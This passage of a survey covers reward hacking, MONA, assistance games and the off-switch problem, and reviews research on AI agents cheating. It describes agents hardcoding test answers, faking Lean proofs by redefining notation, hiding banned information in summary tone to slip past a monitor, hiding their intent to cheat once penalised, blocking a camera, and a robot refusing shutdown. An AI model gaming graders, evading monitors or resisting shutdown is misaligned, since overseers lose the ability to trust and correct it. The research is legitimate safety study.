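Skalse meant reinforcement learning as a type of problem, so the argument doesn't depend on any particular training algorithm.

The prediction about reward came true. DeepSeek had released R1 a few weeks earlier, and training with verifiable rewards soon became a standard part of building frontier models. This training also fits the reasoning in the second and third steps, because a test can confirm that a program works even if nobody has written such a program, so the model needs no example to copy.

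The last step is weaker because most of the theory concerned rewards that a machine infers from people. Unit tests aren't inferred from human behaviour, so results about irrational demonstrators or unidentifiable preferences don't apply to them. The results on proxies do apply, since code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. The work on proxies is therefore much more relevant to the form of reinforcement learning that returned than the work on inferring rewards. Skalse also conceded that the theory doesn't cover whether a trained system pursues the reward it was given, and that this may be the bigger problem.

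### Cheating in frontier models

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. Coding agents have made that claim harder to defend. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes how these agents usually cheat, by writing code that prints the exact answer a test expects, rewriting the test files, or exploiting the grading program. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor could catch such cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When they added the monitor to the training reward and optimised hard, the models kept cheating but stopped writing that they intended to.

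Cheating can also affect behaviour outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that once a model cheated on more than 2% of attempts, it misbehaved more on every test they ran, including tests for deception and for pretending to comply with training. Two released Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed none of this misconduct on the same tests.

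In 2026, a small flaw in a grader let AI agents at Google DeepMind cheat at mathematics. Researchers had 100 agents proving statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and told them not to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the grader blocked four Lean commands but not the one for defining local notation, so an agent could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols without changing its text. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents had honestly solved 37 problems by then, and that they faked solutions to the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they could not stop the cheating.

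Observations like this can't show that agents cheat because they have seen others do it. In a separate incident in 2026, OpenAI agents exchanged exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Vaid, at Harvard Business School, tested the effect directly in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and instructions that forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the test. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions,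 which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the instructions for agents working alone included that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When the team instructions omitted it, only 4 of 68 did.

When agents saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another study, by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend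 on the setting.

The theory only partly fits these experiments. The 2022 definition fits well enough, since passing the faulty test raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. But the agents' behaviour changed because of what they read, while the models' weights stayed fixed, so neither stopping training early nor penalising drift was applicable. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues fits less well, because correct code always fails the faulty test, and a proxy made from that test alone would not correlate with good work in the first place. Skalse was right that misspecified rewards would become a serious practical problem. The theory correctly implies that nearly every grader has some exploitable flaw, but DeepMind could not have used it to identify local notation as a place to look.

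### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to prevent some reward hacking without having to detect it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick that earns reward later. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer must not base this forecast on what actually happened next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step makes sense.

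In one of their three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarised an application without giving the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone, earning 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers had rigged the data so that the correct decision was always to accept "Welsh" applicants and reject "English" ones. Checking whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

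The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above 0.4, although the monitor hardly ever penalised it. It had learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it warned of "very little disposable income". Under MONA, with the same monitor and rewards, the agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

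The monitor made very little difference. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. Keeping later results out of the approval prevented the hacking. When the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the summary, the agent learned to influence that copy and the hacking came back.

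*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), an independent reproduction of another of the experiments, found the same contrast. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and it can earn more by first blocking the camera that is supposed to end the task. The agent blocked the camera 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA.

MONA has two large limitations. It can't prevent hacks that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues' example is code that checks for the expected test cases and returns the stored answers, which is much the same as what Vaid's agents did. MONA also gives up some of what made reward attractive in Skalse's argument. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, Move 37, that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent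 trained with MONA would probably never learn to play it. MONA can still improve on an expert it learns from, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advise against using MONA on today's systems and recommend more monitoring instead.

### Who uses the definitions

Some academic remedies depend directly on a formal definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a faulty proxy with human feedback, and proves that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy. The method takes this target from the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which uses the same condition.

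The companies' work shows little sign of this. Developers were using the KL penalty in RLHF before either definition existed, and Laidlaw and colleagues mainly explained why it works. According to Farquhar and colleagues, most other reward hacking is fixed when somebody notices the bad behaviour and changes the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues remedied the wider misconduct in a stranger way, by adding a line to the prompt during training that told the model reward hacking is acceptable. They think this works because the model has learned from its training text that cheating and other misconduct go together, and the line breaks that association. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post about the result, objects that if the fix is a prompt, "we have no fix". Their explanation depends on what the model has read, which neither formal definition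 takes into account.

Vaid cites the 2022 paper for the term "reward hacking", but uses it for any exploitation of flaws in grading and does not need its mathematics. Most work on frontier models has so far taken only vocabulary and a general warning from the definitions. MONA is a partial exception. Its paper cites neither definition, but it uses another tool from academic safety research, causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent could gain by controlling each part of its environment. Farquhar and colleagues used these diagrams to prove that a MONA agent gains nothing by controlling later states or rewards, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

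## Assistance games and the off-switch problem

Most of the methods described so far settle on a reward function and then train a policy on it. If the reward function is wrong, training does not reward the policy for discovering the error. In an assistance game, the machine starts without knowing the reward function and keeps learning about it from the person it is helping.

### The rules of the game

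Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game as an MDP with two players, a human and a robot. Each player has a set of actions, and the next state depends on both players' actions. The reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ, which stands for whatever the designer doesn't know about the human's preferences. For the coffee robot, θ could be how much its owner cares about the vase.

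1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ, using probabilities that both players know.
2. The human sees θ, and the robot does not.
3. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action and see what the other one did.
4. Both earn the same reward, and the game moves to the next state.

A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total discounted reward. The human's policy can use θ, but the robot's can use only what the robot has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can reduce its history to a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible θ, without losing expected reward.

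A robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from a coffee-drinking owner would try to drink coffee itself, whereas in an assistance game its goal is for her to have some. That flaw is easy to fix. The more important difference from IRL followed by optimisation is that a robot in an assistance game acts while it is still uncertain about the reward. After ordinary IRL, the robot only maximises, and any remaining uncertainty has no effect, because a robot that expects to learn nothing more can replace an uncertain reward with its average and do just as well.

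In an assistance game, the robot can reduce its uncertainty by asking its owner what she wants. Suppose the coffee robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she cares about the vase. Using the earlier numbers, the short way is worth 6 to her if she doesn't care and 1 on average if she does, while the long way is worth 4 either way. If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is the long way, which is worth 4. If it asks, it can take the short way when she doesn't care and the long way when she does, for an average of 5. The robot should therefore ask whenever the interruption takes away less than 1 point, and nobody has to program it to ask questions.

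The human also has reason to act differently, because expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects to see an expert. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.54 to her and a staple 0.46. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.08. A robot using IRL, with no prior knowledge of her preferences, would conclude that she probably likes paperclips much more and make 90 of them, worth 48.6. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.08, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

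A robot that doesn't expect a human to teach it can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the human wants A, but the robot is 70% sure that she wants B. If she puts her block on top, she confirms the robot's mistake. If she puts it at the side, a robot using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that a person building A would always do that and a person building B would do it half the time. Its confidence in A rises from 30% to only 46%, so it finishes B whichever move she makes. A robot that expects her to teach it would instead infer from the side placement that she wants A, because someone who wanted B would have put the block on top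 to leave no doubt. It therefore builds A.

### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal could outweigh this reason. In their game, a machine considers a single action. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the machine off.

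Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting is then worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average. Deferring to a human who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. If she chooses wrongly one time in five, deferring is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, which is still the best option.

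| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a faultless human | Defer to a human who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | +6 | +3.2 |
| 98% | +9.4 | 0 | +9.8 | +7.76 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a human who makes no mistakes is never worse for a machine than acting immediately or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, even if it assigns a 98% probability to good. The human stops the machine only when the action would be bad for her, so deferring prevents bad actions without blocking good ones. This result depends on the machine treating her decision as evidence about what she wants. If the switch worked at random, deferring would never beat the better of the other two options.

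If the human can make mistakes, the machine defers to her only when its confidence is within a certain range. In this example, if she errs one time in five, the machine switches itself off when its confidence is below 33%, defers to her between 33% and 89%, and acts without her above 89%. If she errs only one time in a hundred, it defers up to a confidence of 99.5%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general formula for a noisily rational human and a machine whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the next-best option is

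Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where π′ measures how much a small rise in the action's value increases the chance that she allows it, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second is what the machine would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

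A designer can't make a machine safe just by making it more uncertain about what people want, because that uncertainty also makes it less useful. In simulations, the loss of usefulness was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

The machine in the example stops deferring to the person who errs one time in five when it is 98% confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, based his objection, the problem of fully updated deference, on cases like this. A machine that is uncertain about its goal lets people switch it off because they have information about the goal that it lacks. But the same uncertainty gives it a reason to learn the goal by studying them. Once it has learned all it can, their decisions give it no new information, and it has no further reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell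 and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem, noting that a machine with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide.

Whether this hurts the person depends on whether the machine's confidence is justified. If actions like this one really are good 98% of the time, she gains 1.64 points on average when the machine stops deferring, because she can no longer block good actions by mistake. But if they are good only 60% of the time and the machine is wrongly confident, acting yields −2 points on average, 5.2 fewer than the 3.2 that deferring would have yielded. The machine still calculates a gain of 1.64, as it did in the first case, so its reasoning doesn't protect her.

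A machine can also be uncertain about the wrong things. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between MIRI and Russell's centre at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that is meant to serve human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it would accept correction on that but ignore any objection to the paperclips.

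*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, works out a similar failure in a set of small games. A machine is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In these games, the robot knows that a parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 point and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, so the risky action loses 50 points when θ is 1. In 10% of games, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. When the human orders it to shut down, which is worth 0, the robot refuses because it expects at least 2 points from carrying on, whatever θ is. It loses 50 points in the 5% of games where the error is present and θ is 1. That is an average loss of 2.5 points per game, more than the 2 points that the best possible game can earn.

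Carey then tried several fixes. With a hard-wired switch that overrides the robot's reasoning, the game is once again worth playing. The human orders the safe action, then shuts down any robot that disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can find a way to avoid the switch, the losses return. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. A shutdown reward equal to what the robot expected from continuing helps only if avoiding the switch reduces its reward, and fails if the robot can gain slightly by using the switch's parts for another purpose. Carey recommended a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the program has serious errors. He thought such a system could be described as an assistance game.

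Russell's side doesn't accept that a machine should always defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A machine is right to carry on if it really knows better, but if it only thinks it does, its beliefs are at fault. They therefore advise designers to represent the machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine "will be difficult to correct". *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several kinds of imperfect human, and raises the question of whether designers could give a machine initial beliefs that favour deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a machine that knows a person's preferences perfectly could still need her, because she may know a fact about the world that it has missed.

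These replies describe convincingly how a well-built assistant should behave, but they are much less convincing about off switches, which people need most when the machine is not well built. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a machine's beliefs are right, so the advice to get them right is hard to follow. Skalse and Abate proved that a small error in a model of human behaviour can, in the worst case, put the learned reward far from the true one. Carey adds that a machine can't in practice reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. The point about missing facts holds only while the person knows something the machine doesn't.

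### When the two players see different things

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the game in which the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

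| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. That policy is worth 1 overall. They can raise this to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average, and modern code is worth 2.5, because she knows that any question is about modern code and can refuse on version 1.0. The assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares, because whether it asks also gives her information.

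Garber and colleagues proved that a player who knows everything the other knows can safely make all the decisions. A machine that sees everything the human sees therefore never has to defer. This is the problem of fully updated deference, with facts in place of preferences. When each player knows something the other doesn't, the machine may defer less if the human gets more information, if the machine gets less, or if it can send her more messages. In one case, a single additional message takes the machine from always deferring to almost never deferring.

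In optimal play, the person never does worse than she would with a machine that always asks. In practice, though, an outside observer would find it hard to tell this helpful machine from one that bypasses its off switch because its goal is wrong.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, examined whether a perfectly aligned assistant would ever hide information from its user. In their first example, it reveals information instead. An assistant is installing CUDA on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time, and running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 if it worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the user does best by not running the experiment, which is worth 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging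 back on, even though this reveals its own failures. Lang and colleagues, by contrast, showed that RLHF can teach an agent to hide its failures.

In other cases, the assistant does better by hiding information. Suppose the user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If it has no other way to tell her, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list. An assistant may also misrepresent a choice to learn what she prefers. For example, it might present two similar computers as different types, see which she picks, and use that information when it later has to choose for her.

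Hiding information can also compensate for human error. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because she picks the worse setting more often when she knows the difference is only 1. This result depends on the form of the human model, and either document might work better for real people.

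If an assistant and a rational user could exchange unlimited messages for free, the assistant would not need to hide information. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, since messages take time to read and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. They also prefer the word "interference" to "deception", because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, but few users of a real assistant know its policy that well.

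### Rewarding deference directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) writes deference into the reward instead of deriving it from uncertainty. It gives the machine five separate scores: for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for acting without approval.

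If outcomes range from −20 to +20 and the task has a weight of 1, Nayebi's conditions require a weight of more than 20 on the first score, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. Acting without approval therefore lowers the machine's total by more than 40 points compared with waiting. The machine that was 98% sure of its action gained only 1.64 by not deferring, so it now waits. It would wait at any level of confidence, and however often the human makes mistakes, because task outcomes can differ by at most 40 points.

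Nayebi proves that a machine with these scores is corrigible in a one-step version of the game from Garber and colleagues. If the machine learns its scores from data, the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the error. A corrigible machine is beneficial only if the human switches it off whenever she expects harm and switching it off is not itself harmful on average.

Nayebi motivates the five scores with a proof that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind, including some where it can tamper with its own reward. But the five scores add up to one number, so the large reward for waiting, rather than the split into five scores, solves the one-step game. The theorem is correct, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion.

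The extension to many steps is weaker. It requires each safety margin to exceed anything the machine could gain or lose in all later steps. With the weights in the required order, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, meaning that a reward at the next step counts less than a ninth as much as the same reward now. Even with a discount factor of 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure grows about tenfold with each additional step. Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He suggests ways to measure each of the five scores in a language model but doesn't test the combination.

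### An assistant that helps build houses

For years, assistance games were too hard to solve at any useful size. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor, and in its larger problems the simulated human began to teach the robot. But researchers still worked with fewer than 20 possible goals.

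Theoretical results suggest that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated game between a human and an assistant in which the human's preferences change. They found efficient learning methods that approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm, which real users won't do.

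*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley paper at ICML, gave up exact solutions and guarantees and increased the number of possible goals from fewer than 20 to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In its task, a person and an assistant build a house in an environment based on Minecraft. The site is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. The players have more than 20,000 actions, most of which are unavailable at any given moment.

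Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a simulated human as the partner. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the shared reward also varied with the human's actions, so the clearest pattern it could learn was that building lowered the reward. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it might then learn to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

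AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess. AlphaZero simulates possible moves, which requires the rules and the score. An assistant helping a human build something isn't given the human's plan or next action, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

1. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: probabilities for the assistant's own next action, an estimate of the reward still to come, probabilities for the block type at each position in the finished house, and probabilities for the human's next action.
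2. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate many sequences of actions and favours those that lead to high reward.
3. After a batch of games, training moves the first output towards the search's choices, the second towards the rewards the players actually earned, and the other two towards the real plan and the human's actual actions.

The choice of simulated human matters as much as the choice of algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight human models. Models trained only to earn reward built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The fastest finished 41% of a house in ten minutes, while the real people finished 80%. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation with planning. It finished 75% of the house and predicted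 actions almost as well as the best imitator.

They also trained two assistants using methods that resemble the early stages of language-model training. One learned to predict what a human builder would do, as a pretrained model predicts text. The other was trained further to imitate an expert human assistant, as in supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers searched 540 combinations of training settings to make the comparison fair.

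| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation only | PPO with extra help | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
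| Imitation and planning | Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with search turned off after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during the game.

They then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. Participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built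 the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed others at the same height.

### The case against RLHF, and the distance to a chatbot

Laidlaw and colleagues see assistance games as a replacement for RLHF. They object that RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, so an assistant can gain by fooling the raters. RLHF also usually rewards a single reply, which gives the assistant little reason to stay uncertain, hedge or ask a question. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so an assistant gets no extra reward for only looking helpful.

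The experiment supports only part of this case. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant with RLHF because it is hard to apply to the building task. Raters would have to compare single actions, and it is not obvious whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The fine-tuned assistant represents only the first stage of the usual method. The experiment also did not test the off-switch argument, since the players can only move, place blocks and break them.

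Laidlaw and colleagues outline an assistance game for language models but do not build one. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user who knows the task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. Because the assistant would earn its reward over a whole conversation about a task it doesn't fully know, it would have a reason to ask questions.

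Several things that made the Minecraft task manageable are missing here. A simulated builder chooses among some 20,000 actions, while a simulated user could type almost anything. Recordings of five people were enough to model how people stack blocks, but would not be enough to model how people explain what they want. Most importantly, the Minecraft reward was exact, because the program compared each block with the plan. A language model acting as judge is a learned proxy, so an assistant might gain by fooling the judge even if it can't gain by fooling the user.

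Programming is probably the easiest place to start. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a set of tests as the goal and hiding some of them from the simulated user, so the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the user wouldn't notice. This would be close to existing training with verifiable rewards, but would add a user who knows what the program is for and reveals it gradually.

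## Language-model assistants that infer and ask what users want

Laidlaw and colleagues only outlined an assistance game for language models, but other groups had already built parts of one, mostly under other names. A system comes closer to a full assistance game if it keeps an explicit estimate of how likely each possible user goal is, if it takes some actions, such as asking a question, partly to improve that estimate, and if its developers trained it on the outcome of a whole interaction rather than on one reply at a time.

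The explicit estimate of what the user wants is the least essential part. In the formal game, the robot's policy can depend on everything the robot has observed, so a network that reads the whole conversation could in principle play perfectly without storing any probabilities. But developers can inspect an explicit estimate before the system acts on it.

### Teaching a model to ask

Someone who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe may be vegetarian, but ordinary RLHF does little to encourage the chatbot to ask. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence linking RLHF to fewer follow-up questions and proposes a way to reward useful ones.

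Mixtral played a user with an invented persona, such as a bistro owner who likes art and music. GPT-4 received the persona and wrote an ideal answer to the user's request. Mistral 7B received only the request and had to ask questions. For each combination of request and persona, the researchers simulated ten conversations with up to three rounds of questions. They kept the conversation that made the original Mistral model most likely to give the ideal answer, then fine-tuned Mistral on the kept conversations.

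After two rounds of training, the new model's answers beat the original's on 72% of tasks. The ideal answers were much less probable when a different persona replied, which shows that the model's questions drew out personal information. Training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering, so the researchers also trained it on final answers from its previous version. Training it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead led to hallucinations, probably because those answers contained details the user had never mentioned.

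STaR-GATE teaches a model what to ask but not whether to ask. The researchers varied the number of rounds at random before prompting the model for an answer, and they did not penalize questions. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) also uses the quality of a model's later answer to train it to ask questions.

### Rewarding a reply for what it leads to

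Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, a paper from the same ICML conference as AssistanceZero, leave the choice between asking and answering to the model. A simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, has a goal g that the assistant can't see. To score a reply, the researchers simulate how the conversation might continue and average the results:

score of a reply = average of R(whole conversation, g) over the simulated futures.

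R is the sum of two scores, minus a penalty of up to 1 for length. The first score measures how well the final product meets the goal, and the second is another language model's rating of engagement, from 0 to 1. Simulating two further turns balanced quality and cost well.

In one test, the user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. The trained model first asks about such choices. A reward for immediate helpfulness favours the original model's reply. A reward for immediate task success gives both replies zero, since neither contains a correct program. The multi-turn reward strongly favours the question, which leads to a program that passes every test.

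| Model, from Wu and colleagues | Similarity to target document (BLEU) | Programs passing tests | Mathematics problems solved | Interactivity on documents (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| The same, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| CollabLLM, trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The large gain in interactivity is weak evidence of better help, because a language model scored interactivity and the training reward included a similar score. The gains in task performance are smaller but more convincing.

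Wu and colleagues also tested the programming-trained model on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates grew from 7 to 25 percentage points, so training made the model better at recognising when to ask, but it also led to more needless questions.

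The best evidence comes from 201 people who each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Average satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. An assistant that kept an accurate estimate of the user's goal would not ask again, because the answer would add no information.

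CollabLLM comes close to an assistance game in which the human's policy is fixed, although Wu and colleagues present it as an improvement on RLHF. Only the user knows the goal, the goal affects the reward, and the assistant can get more reward by learning the goal. The engagement score doesn't fit an assistance game, because it can reward a lively conversation that doesn't help the user.

Simulating the user is another weakness, since a language model may keep answering questions after a person would have lost patience. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies this problem, with computing time from Russell's centre at Berkeley.

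### Estimating the goal from words and actions

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, started from the mathematics of assistance games and added language. Inverse planning infers a person's goal by working out which goals would make their behaviour sensible. Their assistant, CLIPS, does this in four steps:

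1. For each possible goal, a planner computes a joint plan for the person and the assistant, using the Boltzmann formula to allow for mistakes.
2. A language model estimates how likely the person would be to say what she said if she were following that plan and describing part of it.
3. Bayes' rule combines her words and actions into a probability for each goal and plan.
4. The assistant takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over those possibilities.

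In one task, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives without saying how many. Suppose she is equally likely to be setting the table for three people or four, and that she would ask after putting out three plates 60% of the time if setting it for three and 10% of the time if setting it for four. The assistant should then be 86% sure that she wants three forks and three knives.

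The assistant has to leave its own actions out of the evidence when it infers the person's plan. Otherwise, it would take its standing still so far as a sign that the plan doesn't need its help, and it might keep standing still.

In a keys-and-doors puzzle with four possible goals and in a simulated household, CLIPS was more accurate and more helpful than both GPT-4V and a system that followed instructions literally. Its inferences also closely matched those of human raters. But CLIPS never asks questions, because its shortcut for choosing actions assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, which leaves no reason to gather information. It also needs a list of goals and a formal description of the environment, which developers can't supply for most chatbot requests.

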